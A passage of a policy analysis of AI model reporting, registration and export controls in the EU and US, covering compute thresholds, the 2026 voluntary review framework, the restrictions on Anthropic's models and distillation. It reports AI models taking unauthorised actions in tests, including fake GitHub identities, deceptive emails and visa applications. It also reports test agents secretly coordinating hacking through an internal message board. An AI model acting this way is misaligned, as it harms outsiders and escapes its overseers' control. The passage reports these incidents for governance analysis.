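The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable measure for now. It combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model requires both more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to produce language, images or video, so a model trained only to play chess does not count even at 10^24 FLOP.

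The AI Act partly follows Heim and Koessler's advice to use compute only as a first filter. A developer can contest a classification that is too strict, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The second correction is weaker because officials first have to learn that the model exists. A distilled model kept inside a company would be harder to notice than R1, which DeepSeek published.

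Regulators could also choose models by capability, revenue or number of users:

| Measure | When officials can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses models that gain ability cheaply |
| Capability | After training, with new tests after each upgrade | Depends on good tests, and a developer might hide abilities |
| Revenue | When the company reports its accounts | Misses well-funded laboratories with few sales |
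| Number of users | After release | Measures reach, and misses internal models |

Capability is closest to what the law is meant to address. The Commission says it may later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and it commissioned research on the alternatives. The JRC (2025), its in-house science service, brought together outside experts who wrote six reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds. Another covered a model's reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

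The Act already uses reach as a criterion in Annex XIII, which presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This test could identify a modest model whose failure would disrupt many companies, but it would be a poor measure of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Revenue is better suited to deciding which developers can afford heavy duties, and New York's law uses it this way.

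Compute is the only measure available before training starts, so there is a strong case for keeping it as the trigger for a short notice, but a much weaker case for using it to decide who must carry out expensive safety work. The Commission could require a notice at 10^25 FLOP and reserve the full duties for models that do well on capability tests, including those trained with less compute. It would then need to test models regularly, including some whose developers never had to send a notice.

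## The US federal reporting rule and its voluntary successor

The United States required reports on large AI models about a year and a half before the European Union did. President Joe Biden imposed the requirement by executive order in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Since June 2026, the Trump administration has invited developers to let officials test their most capable models before release.

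### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president ensure American industry can supply the country's defence. The law lets the president demand reports from companies, inspect their records and take sworn testimony. The order used this power to collect information about AI. It created a reporting duty rather than a register, because it did not ban the release or use of unreported models.

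The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Such a model might help amateurs make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks or deceive the people who are supposed to control it. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. According to the Federal Register (2023), companies that were building such models, or intended to, had to tell the government about:

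- their training plans and the security of the training process
- who owned and held the model weights, and the security around them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously

The order told the Department of Commerce to decide which models and computers were large enough to report. Until it did, these thresholds applied:

| What companies had to report | Threshold |
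|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters in a single data centre | A top speed of 10^20 operations per second |

The biological threshold was one-thousandth of the general one. A model with 5 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens of genetic data takes about 6 × (5 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so its developer would have had to report it, while a chatbot trained with the same compute would have been far below the general threshold.

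Officials could learn from the required cluster reports where someone could train a very large model. At top speed, a cluster at the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. It would need about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the speed used in the earlier European example. The same chips are about twice as fast when they calculate with less precise, 8-bit numbers, so about 51,000 would be enough at that speed. The order did not specify which speed to use.

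The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks.

### The 2024 proposed rule

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published a detailed proposed reporting rule for comment. A company would email BIS a short notice every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, was acquiring or building a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send the company more detailed questions.

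Suppose a company planned to start a large training run on 1 August 2025. It would have had to mention the run in its 15 April notice, which covered plans up to 15 October. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the company would have had until 31 May to answer. BIS could then have returned an incomplete answer for correction within 14 days, or asked for clarification within seven. Officials would have known about the model's planned training and security two months before training began, but test results could only have come later.

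The questions had to cover the three subjects in Biden's order, along with anything else about a model's safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS could add topics. Once a company had nothing new to report, it would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

BIS proposed moving biological models to a separate survey, leaving 10^26 as the rule's only threshold for models. It also proposed raising the minimum network speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The machines would no longer have had to be in one data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting it between two neighbouring buildings.

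The proposal did not explain whether to add together the separate training runs of a model trained in several stages. It applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, and its definition of training included later refinement. A developer that spent 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and the same amount on reinforcement learning would have used 1.4 × 10^26 in total, but could have argued that neither run crossed the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by counting both stages.

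The reporting requirement would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, American organisations and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report it.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-funded technology firms. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one employee. Even a burden several times larger would have been small compared with the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations.

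Because the legal power came from a defence law, BIS had to explain why defence required the information. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough for such products. It also wanted to prepare for foreign adversaries using the models to develop weapons. These were plausible reasons to ask about security and dangerous capabilities, but they would have been a weaker basis for asking about, say, discrimination in hiring.

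The Act required BIS to keep the answers confidential unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defence. Customers would have had no list to check, and a company could release a model without waiting for BIS to accept its answers. Wilfully refusing to answer could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would probably take prison more seriously.

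### One survey, then revocation

BIS had started collecting information before it proposed the rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order, it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. BIS later confirmed that it had received information through the survey. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much officials learned.

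The survey could show what companies were doing at the time, but officials needed the quarterly notices to keep the information up to date. BIS never finalized the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked the order behind it, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

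The executive order allowed BIS to send its reporting survey within three months, while a new law could have taken years. But a new president could end the reporting requirement just as quickly, so companies had little reason to build a permanent system for a rule that might disappear after the election.

### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements with the department. An early draft of a new executive order would have gone much further by requiring 90 days of testing, but the White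 House scrapped it in May, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

Trump signed a voluntary version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to design a framework through which a developer could:

- ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model"
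- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The review window ends when the partners receive the model, which may be before the public launch. If a company planned to give a model to banks and electricity companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 15 October, the government could have it from 1 September.

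The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to design the framework with advice from other offices. The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10^26 operations, but because these tests are secret, it has to ask whether its model is covered. The tests also leave out other dangers, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking might not be covered.

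The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models, and it sets no penalty for not taking part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract hackers, a concern critics also raised about a national registry.

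In *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless calls the order a greater intervention in the AI industry than any before it. That is debatable, since Biden's order was compulsory, although it required companies to describe their models, while Trump's asks them to give access to the models themselves.

### An unpublished framework

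*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed three open questions days before the framework was due: the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework, which the administration decided not to publish.

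Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit its own employees' use.

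Limiting employees' use would restrict a model inside the company before release, but only during the review. A company could still use the model freely for months while developing it, then restrict its staff for the last 30 days.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. The omission could spare their developers a delay, but some of them worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that concern Washington most, although their developers might not have accepted an invitation from the NSA anyway.

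Groups across the political spectrum criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable federal AI rules, wrote: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it could become more burdensome than Biden's approach. On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026). The signatories included the Center for American Progress, on the left, and Americans for Prosperity, on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some details, but wanted the framework's standards, requirements and structure made public. They also warned that rules known only to the largest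 companies could disadvantage smaller ones.

The argument that the framework is really a licence depends on two events before officials finished it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic and that every frontier developer now faces the threat of export controls.

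OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, and a company that waits for approval behaves much as it would under a licence. But the government's action against Anthropic was not a punishment for refusing to join the framework, which did not yet exist, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. A better test of whether the framework is voluntary in practice would be a developer publicly declining a review and releasing its model anyway, which none seems to have done.

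### The accord and Clayton's task force

During the summer, AI models from several companies broke into outside computer systems during testing, and the White House responded with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

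Five days later, Trump announced a task force to be led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump had ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

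*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for AI companies to report problems such as breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

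This begins to resemble a reporting duty again, though the task force has not announced a deadline, a definition of a reportable incident or a legal penalty. Companies may still report because they fear export controls or value their government contracts. If so, they will have to guess how serious a problem must be before the government expects a report.

### Testing a model or reading a form

Officials who use a model themselves can learn things that its developer's written answers would not reveal. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and key cyber safeguards switched off. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the software website GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute still did not fully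 understand why the models did this. A developer whose own tests had missed this behaviour could not have described it on a form.

But officials have to know about a model before they can ask to test it. The proposed 2024 rule would have helped with this much more than the voluntary framework does:

| | 2024 proposed rule | 2026 voluntary framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a plan for one | A developer's decision to take part |
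| When officials hear of the model | Up to six months before training | Usually close to release |
| What officials receive | Written answers and the developer's test results | Access to the model |
| Models for internal use only | Covered | Seen only if the developer offers them |
| Open-weight models | Covered | Apparently left out |
| Large computing clusters | Covered | Not covered |
| A company that stays silent | Breaks the law | Faces no stated penalty |

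The most important difference is in the coverage of internal models. Reporting under the 2024 rule did not depend on release, so a developer would have had to report a large enough training run even if it never planned to sell the model. The voluntary review takes place shortly before launch, so it misses models with no launch date. The 2024 rule would have covered many of the powerful unreleased models that Axios described in November 2026, provided their training runs exceeded the threshold.

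The 2024 rule would still not have covered some of what happened inside the companies. OpenAI researchers traced the hack of Hugging Face back to early May 2026, when agents in a test of an unreleased model began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial hacking methods and divided up the work. OpenAI would have sent notices under the rule on 15 April and 15 July, but neither would have alerted officials in May, because a list of planned training runs does not include what models do between the quarterly dates. To learn of such activity in time, officials would need companies to have a duty to report incidents quickly, such as the one in the European AI Act.

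Neither scheme specifically covers how much AI contributes to building new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October 2026 that companies be required to disclose this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The information would matter because a company whose models do much of its research could improve them faster than officials expect, without a matching rise in training compute. BIS might have asked about it under the 2024 rule's open-ended question on safety and national security. But companies would need a common way to measure AI's contribution. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but a few good ideas for experiments could matter far more than thousands of lines of routine code.

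Voluntary access therefore lets officials examine the models they receive more closely, but a compulsory notice would give them a more complete list of models to ask about. The two would work well together, because a developer could report a large training run in advance and officials could then choose which finished models to test, including any the company meant to keep for itself. The government would need a legal right to test them, since a company could otherwise report a model and refuse the test.

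### The bills in Congress

Executive orders cannot settle these questions for long, and members of Congress have proposed several bills. These differ in whether they require registration or notice, and whether a company could release a model without doing so.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the strictest version in September 2023. Their framework, an outline rather than a bill, called for an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Licensing would have included registering information about the models. In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to provide materials such as code, training data and weights at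 the department's request. Releasing a model without complying would be unlawful and carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The 2025 bill does not require an official to approve each model, so a developer that cooperated with testing could release a model with poor results unless Congress passed another law. But a developer that kept its model from the testers would face a fine of $1 million a day, which would probably influence a large company much more than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine.

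| Proposal | Registration or notice | What a developer must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework (2023) | Registration as part of licensing | Obtain a licence |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Compulsory participation in a testing programme | Comply with the programme's demands |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (2026) | Public register of large developers | Register the company, but not each model |
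| Warner's bill (2026) | Public register of models | Register the model and give the NSA access at least 21 days earlier |

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wants to put a civilian agency in charge, whose decisions Congress and the public can question. Warner's bill would give the NSA a central role and require much of what is voluntary under the 2026 framework. Its 21-day minimum is shorter than the framework's 30-day maximum, but every company with a covered model would have to provide access. A fixed waiting period alone would not let officials forbid a release, but it would give them time to find a problem and use another power, such as export controls.

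Trahan also worked with the Republican representative Jay Obernolte on a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework at about the same time, in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes the Obernolte–Trahan draft as covering transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models, and also mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), which would require evaluations of certain AI models before companies deploy them. Requiring a company to evaluate a model is a weaker control than requiring it to wait for a government decision, because the company can launch as soon as it finishes the evaluation.

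The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This would be more open than a private request or an unexpected export control, but it could also be slower. If criminals were already using a model to hack hospitals, officials would need to act before defending the decision in court.

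None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again to revive them.

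## Restricting users and countries through export controls

While those bills are pending, American officials can use export control law to decide who may use a model and where. The law requires a company to get a licence from BIS before it sends certain sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. Revealing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California also counts, as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. BIS has applied this law to AI models through a general rule in January 2025, which it never enforced, and through a letter in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models.

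### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the general rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before President Biden left office. The bureau repeated the concerns about weapons and cyberattacks behind Biden's reporting order and also warned of mass surveillance. Most of the rule dealt with AI chips, but it also added a control on model weights. Anyone exporting the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations would need a licence or an exemption, whatever the destination.

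For example, a model with 1 trillion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would have crossed the threshold, since 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26.

The rule sorted the world into three groups, which Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) calls tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Sending them controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No individual licence if the storage site meets security standards |
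| 2 | Most of the world, including Poland, India, Israel and Singapore | BIS would normally refuse a local company |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | BIS would normally refuse |

A company's tier depended on its headquarters as well as its location, so a London firm with a parent in Beijing counted as Chinese. A Polish company would normally have been refused the weights of a controlled American model, but an American company could have stored the same weights in its own secure data centre in Warsaw. The Polish government had some reason to feel insulted, since Poland belongs to both NATO and the European Union.

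BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, which include most advanced AI chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this claim or that foreign developers would know about it.

The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than was needed to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks. For example, if matching that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would need no licence, because foreigners could already download a better one. The exemption therefore grew whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, released a stronger open-weight model.

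The Diffusion rule's controls applied to copies of the weights, so they did not stop a foreign customer from using a model over the internet while the weights stayed on the developer's computers. The rule therefore did little to restrict who could use a model.

### Conditions for data centres

The rule's most detailed conditions applied to companies that wanted large numbers of AI chips outside the Tier 1 countries. BIS could approve such a company as a "validated end user", which would spare it from seeking a licence for each shipment. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the company would have to:

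- count its chips and report the totals twice a year
- keep records for five years and let BIS audit them
- vet the staff who could enter the data centre unescorted
- have an accredited outside assessor certify its security every year

Companies seeking approval for a single country also had to give BIS a list of their current and potential customers. BIS could revoke the approval of a company that broke the conditions.

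The data centre had to keep model weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the data centre could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed set of functions through it. For an 800-gigabyte weights file, the threshold was about 51 kilobytes per second. An ordinary office internet connection is much faster, so this restriction would have applied to nearly every connection to the machines holding the weights.

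None of these conditions took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Trump administration objected to the paperwork and argued that treating dozens of countries as second-class partners would damage diplomatic relations. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

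GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later and that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. The rule offers a detailed draft of conditions but no evidence of how well they work, because companies had no experience of complying with it.

### The proposed rule on cloud customers

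A developer that cannot buy AI chips can often rent them. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024).

A cloud company and its foreign resellers would have to verify each foreign customer's identity and collect their name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. If the company learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have 15 days to tell BIS. The Commerce Department could then ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries.

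If a company in Malaysia rented 20,000 chips in Texas for three months, the cloud provider would know who was paying and might suspect a large training run from the scale of the work. But it might not know what the model could do, because the customer's code and data may be private.

BIS had not finalised the proposal by January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the reports on training. The identity checks did not depend on Biden's order because they came from one that Trump had signed in January 2021. The Diffusion rule contained a weaker version of the same idea. In it, BIS warned cloud companies that helping a firm from outside Tier 1 to train a controlled model was a red flag, and advised them to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

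The proposal concerned people who rent computers to train their own models. It would not have covered someone who subscribes to a finished chatbot, although registration rules could require developers to check their customers in a similar way.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Requests to it about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology went to an older model instead (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available for defensive security work through an invitation-only programme of about 200 firms.

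Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a problem it considered minor.

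The order was meant to keep both models from foreigners, including those inside the United States, such as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including American hospitals and banks.

The government then relaxed the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for a few days the listed organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5.

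On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. This arrangement is close to conditional registration for one company, except that the government did not publish the conditions or explain how it would judge a breach.

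The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used a power over emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used, according to an export control expert whom Reuters consulted. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. The letter treated access to a model over the internet as an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that BIS lacked it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to settle doubts about existing powers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

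At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, although ordinary licence applications can involve the Departments of State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS could limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. His remark supports the Center for American Progress' argument that the process is less voluntary than it looks.

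A private letter also leaves room for suspicion about motives. Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. There is no public evidence that this dispute caused the June order, but without a published standard, outsiders could not check whether Lutnick would have treated another company the same way.

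Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with transparent rules and technical evidence. A register could provide such a process if Congress wrote the conditions and the limits on officials' discretion into the law.

### How conditional registration would work

In a conditional register, the developer would know the restrictions before it released the model. The process could have six steps:

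1. The developer registers the model and lists each version separately, with the safeguards on each.
2. The regulator attaches conditions to each version. They set out the approved classes of user and the excluded countries, and require the developer to identify its customers and protect the weights.
3. The developer checks customers against the conditions and keeps a record of each decision.
4. Inspectors audit the records and try to get past the developer's checks.
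5. If inspectors find a breach, the regulator suspends access for a customer, a country or a version.
6. If the developer lied in its filing or keeps breaking the conditions, the regulator removes the model from the register, and using it becomes unlawful.

The third step separates this system from licensing. If the regulator approves a class, such as electricity companies, the developer can admit any electricity company that passes the checks, much as a shop can sell a restricted pesticide to any certified applicator. In the June letter, Lutnick approved each organisation by name, which amounts to licensing customers one at a time. Officials may need to do this for a few extremely dangerous models, but individual approval is slow and lets them favour particular companies.

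### An example with two versions

Anthropic already offers one model in two versions by its own choice. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. A register could turn an arrangement like this into a legal duty. The conditions for an imaginary model might be:

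| | General version | Vetted version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone outside the excluded countries | Approved infrastructure operators, security firms and biomedical laboratories |
| Identity checks | Phone number, payment details and location | Company records, ownership and named users |
| Safeguards | Block dangerous requests | Relaxed for the approved work |
| Records | Account details for five years, conversations for 30 days | The same, plus the reasons for approval and a log of each user's activity for five years |
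| First response to a breach | Close the account or strengthen the safeguard | Suspend the customer |

The five-year period comes from the Diffusion rule. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and admitted this put some customers off. Keeping everyone's conversations for five years would create a huge store of private information that hackers could steal.

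A water company in Ohio applies for the vetted version to look for weaknesses in its own software. The developer confirms that the company exists, checks who owns it and gives access to 12 named engineers. A security firm in Singapore also applies, but its parent company is in Shanghai. If China is an excluded country and the condition depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, the developer must refuse the firm access.

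A freelance researcher in Brazil who finds software flaws for a living and reports them to the companies responsible fits none of the approved classes. She has to use the general version, which refuses to help with much of her work. Organisations are easier to vet than individuals, so some useful people will be excluded. A professional certificate, like the one for pesticide applicators, could qualify her for access.

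The conditions should require only what the developer can check. Anthropic could not sort millions of users by nationality in an evening. It could much more easily have supplied a list of organisations. The 26 June letter avoided the nationality problem by covering each organisation's foreign employees. If a regulator wants nationality checks, it should limit them to the vetted version and give the developer time to collect the documents.

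Suppose the vetted version has 200 customers, 10 of which have secretly shared their access. If inspectors pick 40 customers at random and always recognise a breach, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10. A small agency could manage that many inspections. The general version might have a hundred million users, so inspectors would have to test the developer's screening instead, for example by opening accounts under false names and seeing how many the developer stops.

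Suppose a researcher finds a serious way around the general version's cybersecurity safeguards. The regulator could order the developer to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until it fixes the problem. Students could still use the general version for essays, and the water company could keep the vetted version. Commerce might have been able to take a narrower step like this in June if it had agreed on one with Anthropic in advance.

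The regulator would still need to judge how serious the problem was, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scale that the company began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique for getting around safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A law could allow suspension only above a certain score. The regulator or an independent body it chooses should do the scoring, because a company has an interest in a low score for its own model.

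### Weights that anyone can download

The conditions work only while the developer controls the model. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. By early December the model led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot could not recall the copies that people have downloaded, even if it deleted its own.

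A regulator therefore has to act before publication. It could require a developer to offer the model only from its own computers for the first few months, so that people can find dangerous abilities while the developer can still correct them. It could also ask what went into the training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Unlike a ban on certain customers, this protection stays in the weights after publication. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so the published model was still far better at hacking. A skilled user could also try to restore the missing ability with more training.

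An American regulator could not have imposed any of this on Moonshot. It could at most forbid American cloud companies to offer the model.

Moonshot's decision also reveals a weakness in the Diffusion rule's exemption for closed models, which compared models by their average score on common benchmarks. If an open-weight model did well on most subjects but had lost some of its hacking ability, publishing it could have lifted the restrictions on a closed model with the same average score and full hacking ability. A better rule would compare specific dangerous abilities and keep a closed model restricted until a published model could do the same harm.

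### Copying a model through its answers

People in an excluded country can benefit from a model without having its weights. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

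Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more plausible as a complete explanation, since DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning produced large gains, but distillation could be important under either view.

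Distillation is hard to detect from a single account. DeepSeek trained the smaller models described earlier on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model. A company could collect that many from an American model by spreading the requests over 1,000 accounts for 30 days. Each account would send about 27 requests a day, no more than a busy programmer might.

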